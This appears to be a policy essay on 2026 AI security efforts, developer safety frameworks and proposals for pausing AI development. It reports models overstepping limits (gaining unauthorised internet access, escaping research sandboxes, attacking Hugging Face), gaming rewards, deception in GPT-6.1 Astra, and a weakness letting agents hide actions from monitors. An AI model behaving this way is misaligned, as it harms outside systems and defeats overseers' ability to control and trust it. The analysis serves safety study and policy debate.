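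The testers were mainly checking whether a flaw was real, while a maintainer also has to decide whether it matters given how people use the software. Curl is also only one project, and Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which produces encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those he gets from people, and sometimes better. Still, someone who knows the project has to spend time judging whether a flaw matters, and there are few such people.

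### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic recognised the problem early. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, but the programme then included only about 200 organisations.

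In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos in six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 appeared less than three months later. One open-weight model is enough to give attackers around the world a similar tool, although it does not refute a prediction about "many" companies.

In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits were for fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating the search for flaws and their repair, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted that "credits are not maintainers", so they mainly benefit projects that already have people who can use them.

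The free scanner that Anthropic launched in October has the same limit. Maintainers who sign up receive Claude's reports without waiting for human review, but they have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that can already keep up with its reviewed reports, so the projects with the fewest people will gain the least.

Anthropic also replaced Glasswing's separate access arrangements that month with three levels of access to its strongest models. Qualified security professionals can now apply for one of these levels, and Glasswing members move to one of them.

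In November Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027 it will aim to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it made the change because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, will also cut its deadline from 90 days to 30, but in two steps ending in January 2028.

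The case for a shorter deadline depends on how quickly other people find the same flaws. If someone else has a 2 per cent chance of finding a given flaw each month, about 6 per cent of flaws will be found within 90 days, and there is little harm in waiting. If the chance is 20 per cent, a fifth will be found within 30 days and nearly half within 90. Secrecy then protects users much less, and a deadline that hurries maintainers could make users safer.

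But a short deadline works only if maintainers can meet it. If they can't, Anthropic may publish the flaw two months earlier than before, while users still have no fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers some protection. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. This pacing is probably necessary, but it means the number of available maintainers limits how much the surge can achieve.

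### Why earlier repair capacity mattered

Suppose defenders find *F* flaws and can repair *r* of them a month during a head start of *T* months. The number they repair in time is the smaller of *F* and *r* × *T*. With 5,000 known flaws, 90 repairs a month and five months, they repair 450. Doubling the number of known flaws would not change that total, but doubling the repair rate would raise it to 900. Finding more flaws can still help if it lets maintainers fix the most dangerous ones first, but somebody has to review the reports to identify those.

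Hiring more maintainers once the head start has begun comes too late to help much. If a new maintainer needs four months to learn a project's code, someone hired when a five-month head start begins is useful for only one month of it, while someone hired a year earlier is useful for all five.

Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. If a skilled developer costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million that Anthropic donated at the launch could pay for 20 developers for a year, and $100 million could pay for 500. Anthropic could not simply have exchanged its credits for salaries, because the credits probably cost it less than their face value, and hiring 500 suitable people within a few months would have been very difficult. A smaller sum spent on maintainers every year before 2026 would have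 been far easier to use well.

Safer programming languages could have reduced the number of repairs needed. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed about 95 published flaws with numbers from the standard public catalogue. About two-thirds were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. But rewriting old programs in them takes years, and would not have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, an error in how the software checked certificates. Anthropic suggests that models like Mythos could help with the rewriting.

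Faster updating helps at the last stage, which Glasswing affects least. Anthropic advises developers to make updates as easy as possible to install, and organisations to spend less time testing them first. It also recommends measures that help even against flaws nobody has found yet, such as requiring more than a password to log in. These measures would all have kept their value if Mythos had arrived years later, so their carry-over is high.

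Steady effort alone would not have been enough. Google and its partners have offered open-source projects free automated testing since 2016, but millions of automated tests missed the flaw in the video software. Mythos found flaws that older tools and many years of human review had missed, and the repairs will remain useful whether the worst attacks come next month or in ten years. Glasswing was therefore worth doing, but Anthropic put most of its support into model use even though the greatest shortage was of people to check and repair flaws.

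The unrepaired flaws are a liability. Anthropic now holds records of tens of thousands of suspected flaws in software that people use every day, and anyone who stole them could skip much of the work of finding flaws. Unless repairs catch up, finding more flaws makes the records more valuable to steal.

AI may eventually relieve the shortage of people. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write fixes, and Anthropic includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can. But people still have to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything. Claude Security requires a person to approve every fix, and in October Anthropic still described human review as its bottleneck. If models became reliable enough to do most of that checking, defenders could repair far more during a short head start, and the number of maintainers they had hired beforehand would matter less.

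## How OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for dangerous capabilities in 2026

Project Glasswing's head start was too short to train more people to repair software. AI developers have a similar problem with their own models, because the next dangerous capability arrives before some safeguards can be built. OpenAI and Anthropic use triggers, which means they name a capability in advance and specify the safeguards they will need once a model has it.

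### Naming a capability instead of a date

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers now have one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

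Anthropic's early policies also attached safeguards to capability levels. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, still has thresholds but separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

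| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | None |
| At the top threshold | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Anthropic follows its own plan and recommends stricter measures to the industry |
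| Who decides | OpenAI, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board approval |

The missing cyber threshold mattered because the emergencies of 2026 concerned cyber capabilities. Anthropic acted anyway, but outsiders could not have known from the policy which safeguards to expect.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The roadmap resembles steady investment more than a trigger, since staff work towards its goals whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will protect work that can conflict with its commercial priorities. In April Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by starting two ambitious security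 research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both are early steps, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic will finish the harder work in time.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. A footnote weakened the pledge by letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

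Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also claims that no one can yet meet some of the highest security standards.

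Fixed thresholds had also proved hard to choose. In 2024 Anthropic withdrew a rule that automatically required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. It had decided that the level of ability it first set as the threshold did not require those safeguards.

Williams and Freund object that a real pause would have been a convincing signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting, and they note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund still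 ended up more positive than they began, because they think an honest policy is better than a pledge the company would not have kept.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a narrower one. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will end when Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment may seldom apply, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

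Anthropic has still stopped some work and postponed some training since dropping its old pledge, but those pauses lasted weeks. Events in 2026 did not test the hard case, in which safeguards remain inadequate for a year while a rival moves ahead.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025, before it had a High model, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach that level in cybersecurity, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first High model on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

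Those dates are almost seven months apart, but OpenAI had less time to prepare because it requires Critical safeguards during development. The deadline was therefore no later than 7 August, six months after the first High model. Some controls were not ready, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements.

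OpenAI was better prepared for misuse by customers, because it had strengthened its protections with each release since February. On a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, refusals alone are not enough. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success against Astra, and would almost certainly succeed against Sol. OpenAI therefore also watches for suspicious accounts, and it planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

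OpenAI was further behind on containing models inside the company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on models its staff were using and on the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products, which it had not applied to its own research, would have prevented the incident that led to its first pause.

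Astra was not involved in that incident, so the models that caused it were below the Critical threshold, and a trigger set at that threshold did not apply to them. OpenAI now requires monitoring of any model at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and all evaluations that involve tools.

Seven months was enough for OpenAI to prepare a restricted release that met its own standards, but not to secure the company's development work.

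### The pauses

Between April and September, AI models at both companies gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing or training. Both companies stopped a good deal of work in response.

| Developer | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
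| OpenAI | Work on Astra without the new controls | In stages; a significant part was still paused on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |

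OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training began on 20 September, about three weeks after the company had restarted its largest run under new security requirements. A configuration error had given a research model limited access to the internet. The pause has ended, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

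OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said no route was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The August work had evidently left important gaps, some of which were exposed only after a second failure.

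OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the predecessor its most aligned model to date, so good behaviour in one version did not automatically carry over to the next.

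### Anthropic's earlier surge

Anthropic's largest security effort began before the emergency. In early April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also switched to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

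That month Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks. Some tasks allowed *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its trainers wanted, and staff could no longer check new tasks as fast as other teams produced them. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the tasks and kept them out until they were fixed.

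To see what might have happened without the spring clean-up, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. It also tried to satisfy an automated grader by giving advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training and several public models behaved much better in the cyber simulations. The experiment suggests that the clean-up was worthwhile, although the bad tasks were far more concentrated than they would have been in ordinary training.

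During the surge, Anthropic secured its own systems but paid less attention to evaluations, where the incidents happened, especially those run by outside partners. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Representative Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### How early safeguards have to start

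Some safeguards are quick to build. During its summer pause, Anthropic created a classifier, a smaller program that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. The company-wide security effort took two to three months, even with 150 extra engineers. Protecting against theft by a well-resourced state takes much longer, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned. Nobody can reliably say how long alignment will take, and Anthropic calls alignment unsettled science.

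A simple calculation shows when to start. Suppose that each month a safeguard is ready before it is needed costs *h*, and each month it is late costs *k*, in lost work or in danger. Let *F* be the probability that the dangerous capability will have arrived by the planned completion date. Postponing completion by a month saves *h* if the capability has not arrived and costs *k* if it has. The best date is therefore the one at which

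F·k = (1 − F)·h, or F = h/(h + k).

If having a safeguard a month late is nine times as bad as having it a month early, the developer should have it ready by the time there is a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous capability has arrived. Suppose a model reaches a warning level, and the developer expects the dangerous level to follow 4 to 14 months later, with every date equally likely. The chance reaches 10 per cent 5 months after the warning. If the safeguard takes 3 months to build, the developer can start 2 months after the warning, but if it takes 12, the developer should have started 7 months before the warning. Waiting for the warning to start a 12-month safeguard leaves an 80 per cent chance that the capability will arrive before the safeguard is ready.

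A developer can wait for a trigger, without guessing dates, only if the safeguards are quick to build. For slower safeguards, it has to act on a forecast or choose an earlier warning level. Anthropic mentions the second option in its policy, where it suggests adding easier-to-measure thresholds that would come before its automated-research threshold and trigger less demanding safeguards. OpenAI did something similar for biology in June 2025, when it described stronger safeguards as its models approached its High capability threshold.

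### Knowing when a trigger has been reached

An early threshold helps only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, models already score near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, so the tests can no longer measure much improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

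OpenAI reduced this problem with Astra by starting the new controls once it could not rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. Such a rule causes false alarms, but starting earlier is worth a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

Around the beginning of December, OpenAI proposed common thresholds based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might therefore give an early warning of stronger models in general, but it would be a poor measure of a particular danger such as hacking.

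Even a clear trigger does not guarantee that the safeguard works. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Regular checks on existing safeguards would have caught this sooner than any new threshold.

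### Safety cases before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used them. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

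A trigger brings in strict measures when somebody finds that a model has become dangerous, while a safety case requires the developer to argue that the next run is safe before continuing it, whatever the tests have found. Requiring a safety case would help with saturated tests, since an uninformative result could no longer count in the developer's favour. It would also make safety work a regular part of training instead of an emergency response, because a run could not go on without a finished argument.

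The argument depends on evidence that is often poor. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found. OpenAI accepts that developers will struggle to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI would also judge its own cases, at least at first. Mowshowitz is unsure that full safety cases would be enough but thinks they would be far better than current practice.

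OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

### How competition erodes steady spending

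Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also applies to ordinary safety budgets. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a company used all its computing to run monitored models, it would get about 17 per cent less work from the same computing budget. With computing power doubling every year, that is a delay of about three months. The actual delay is smaller because monitoring covers only part of a company's computing, but a rival that skipped monitoring could still close part of a lead of a few months.

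OpenAI's two main halts in training lasted 25 days in total, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September. That total doesn't account for the people whose systems the agents entered, who bear much of the harm but have no say in a developer's budget, or for the chance that the next incident will be much worse. A company that considers only its schedule might think it would lose less time by skipping the monitoring and pausing when something goes wrong. Competition can thus make steady safety spending look wasteful to a company even when it is worth the money to everyone else.

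OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Shared rules would address both problems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Companies can also learn from each other without such rules. For example, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

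At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving over 100 more employees to safety work. Amodei announced this in an essay that also called for the whole industry to slow down, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The delay could run past January if the safeguards are not good enough, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

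Acting before an incident is an improvement on the summer. But this was Anthropic's second large transfer of staff in eight months, which suggests that its normal safety staffing was too low. Williams and Freund suggested in the spring that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. Such a commitment would keep people working on slow safeguards between emergencies. Without outside enforcement, though, Anthropic could drop it as it dropped the pledge to pause.

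## Proposals to spend a lead on a pause

Anthropic gave up some weeks of progress when it postponed its next training run to make time for safety work. Several proposals would do the same on a much larger scale. The leader in AI would stop or slow down while it was still ahead, study the systems it already had, and return to full speed before its rivals caught up. This is a way of converting a lead into knowledge, which researchers keep after the lead is gone. A pause also requires a much smaller lead than dominance does. A few months may be far too short to disarm a rival but long enough to find out why a model misbehaves.

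### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is deciding when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may come along, but the patient may die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. If people who survived its launch could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, launching it at once would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

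Waiting can lower that chance. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r)·ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, waiting does not pay. It gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
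|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if the research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is so fast that it will soon be finished.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. The fastest gains might last weeks or months, and slower but still rapid ones about a year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers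 can test how dangerous the system is, they should let the results determine the length of the pause, deploying soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

The pause in Bostrom's analysis is short partly because he counts only people alive now. He leaves future generations to later work, but in 2003 he argued that when they are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Also, nobody has yet observed the burst of safety progress.

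His calculations also leave out rivals, which he discusses separately. He finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use its own lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. Hurrying to AGI could shorten the lead further, because a developer that gets there quickly under fierce competition will probably have rivals close behind and so little time to pause.

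### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asks developers to slow down earlier, while models still lack the most dangerous abilities. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, stronger agents behaving this way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

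He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research, testing and more careful operations. He does not want them to stop training. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models.
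- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they can, although compliance will be hard to verify, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes.

Amodei and Bostrom disagree about when researchers can learn most. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight, so he thinks a year of studying them would be worthwhile. Bostrom expects the largest gains only once the decisive system exists. Amodei's timing is better only if lessons from today's models mostly apply to much stronger ones.

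A year or two is also more time than most leaders have. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country could stop for only about a year before its rival caught up. Amodei therefore also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, to lengthen the lead that American companies could use for a pause.

He published a second essay around the beginning of December. In it, he claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and accepts that a company can still improve the industry's practices from second place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company. But he thinks its standards are still far too low, and that it encourages others to race by competing at the frontier.

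### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, proposes the longest of these pauses. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They let AI advance under joint supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, then hold it there until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario and wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

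In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design and make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. Finally, they move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

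During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while other AIs and people watch them. The plan assumes that guards and monitoring can contain these AIs even if they are untrustworthy, but could not contain a superintelligence. In the plan, China agrees to the pause because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would gain from enforced limits that kept the two sides level.

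Alexander also gives three reasons why the pause should not last much longer. Arms-control deals break down, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might produce a decisive military AI after a little more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on university equipment, which no inspector could keep track of. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the first two reasons for rejecting a permanent pause, which the scenario calls Plan S.

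The scenario's alternatives, which the AI Futures Project worked out in less detail, include one country using its lead to pause alone. That country needs no treaty or inspectors, but it can pause only until its rival catches up, and the rival's models become more dangerous in the meantime.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines both kinds of pause, alone and by agreement. This November working paper builds on his earlier division of the danger into state hazard, from the models in use, and step hazard, from advancing to stronger ones. At any moment the total is

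λ = (h + k·v)·e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, v is the speed of advance, k is the step hazard for each unit of advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets v to zero, leaving only the state hazard, which shrinks as S grows. In Gan's main case, a year of ordinary safety research cuts both hazards to 36 per cent of what they would have been. He chose that rate, which nobody has measured, to fit a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent.

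The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, and its AI systems can also cause a catastrophe.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
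| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone slows throughout, with more safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone keeps under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column applies only if whoever reaches the top level first can make the other country's AI safe, perhaps by intervening. Otherwise, a leader that pauses alone achieves little, because the follower's models later become just as dangerous. Even a two-year mutual pause leaves a very high risk unless the follower also does enough safety research.

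The risk ceiling does worse than racing because it slows the leader most near the end, when models are strongest, letting the follower catch up. This is a problem for Bostrom's late pause. In Gan's main case, the leader does best by pausing at the start of the 18 months. If the same progress takes 36 months, the best time to start the pause is month 15. But Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, which rules out the late burst of safety progress that Bostrom relies on. Whether a leader should pause early or late therefore depends on how large that burst is and how close the follower is.

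### Why a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause

A follower advances through its own research and through spillover, which Gan calls diffusion. Spillover is fast when the leader is far ahead because there is much to copy. It slows as the gap closes, and the follower has to rely on its own research.

In the simplest version of the model, if the leader stops with a gap of G, the follower catches up after

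T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. Suppose the follower advances by one unit a month and is six units behind, so its lag is six months. If 0.8 of each unit comes from spillover and 0.2 from its own research, it covers the first three units in about four months. The last three take about eight. That gives the 12 months that the AI Futures Project had estimated. Gan worked backwards from those 12 months to the share of spillover, so his model explains how the two estimates fit together but does not confirm either.

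Policies that reduce spillover can lengthen the pause. In Gan's full model, halving the spillover rate adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security against theft could therefore give safety researchers more time than a moderate tightening of chip controls.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the model, it stays ahead if it spends just 0.85 per cent of its computing power on making AI models more capable, and it then takes 47 months to finish instead of 18. But the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, and the chance of catastrophe is still 67 to 72 per cent.

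### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can do its secret research faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart.

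Gan then asks whether governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent it. He gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors uncover cheating at a rate of m times a month, and the other country restarts if they do so within w months. The cheater is then back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

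3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, or m·w ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. From then on, in this example, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

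| What Gan changes | How long cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | to month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | to month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | to month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | to month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | to month 10.9 |
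| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | never begins |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more attractive. The figure for cheaper monitoring means something different from the others because Gan's example pause lasts only three years. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so his game no longer applies.

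These inputs are scenario assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, half the risk his own simulations produce. At the simulated risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so the rival would not believe its threat to restart. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only to month 10.4. The dates are less convincing than the general result that the other side has less time to respond as the computing power available to a cheater grows.

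Deterrence in this model also gives weak protection. At the start of the pause, inspectors need to catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time to make cheating unprofitable, so 68 per cent of any attempts would succeed. The most thorough inspections that both governments would pay for catch about 49 per cent. A government that cared more about being overtaken than about its average payoff would want much better odds before it agreed to pause.

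### Could Plan A last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Even with both cheaper monitoring and matched safety research, his equations imply that cooperation in a pause of that length could last only until about month 42. For it to last until month 60, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as he assumes, and by then the leader would have only about a month to respond.

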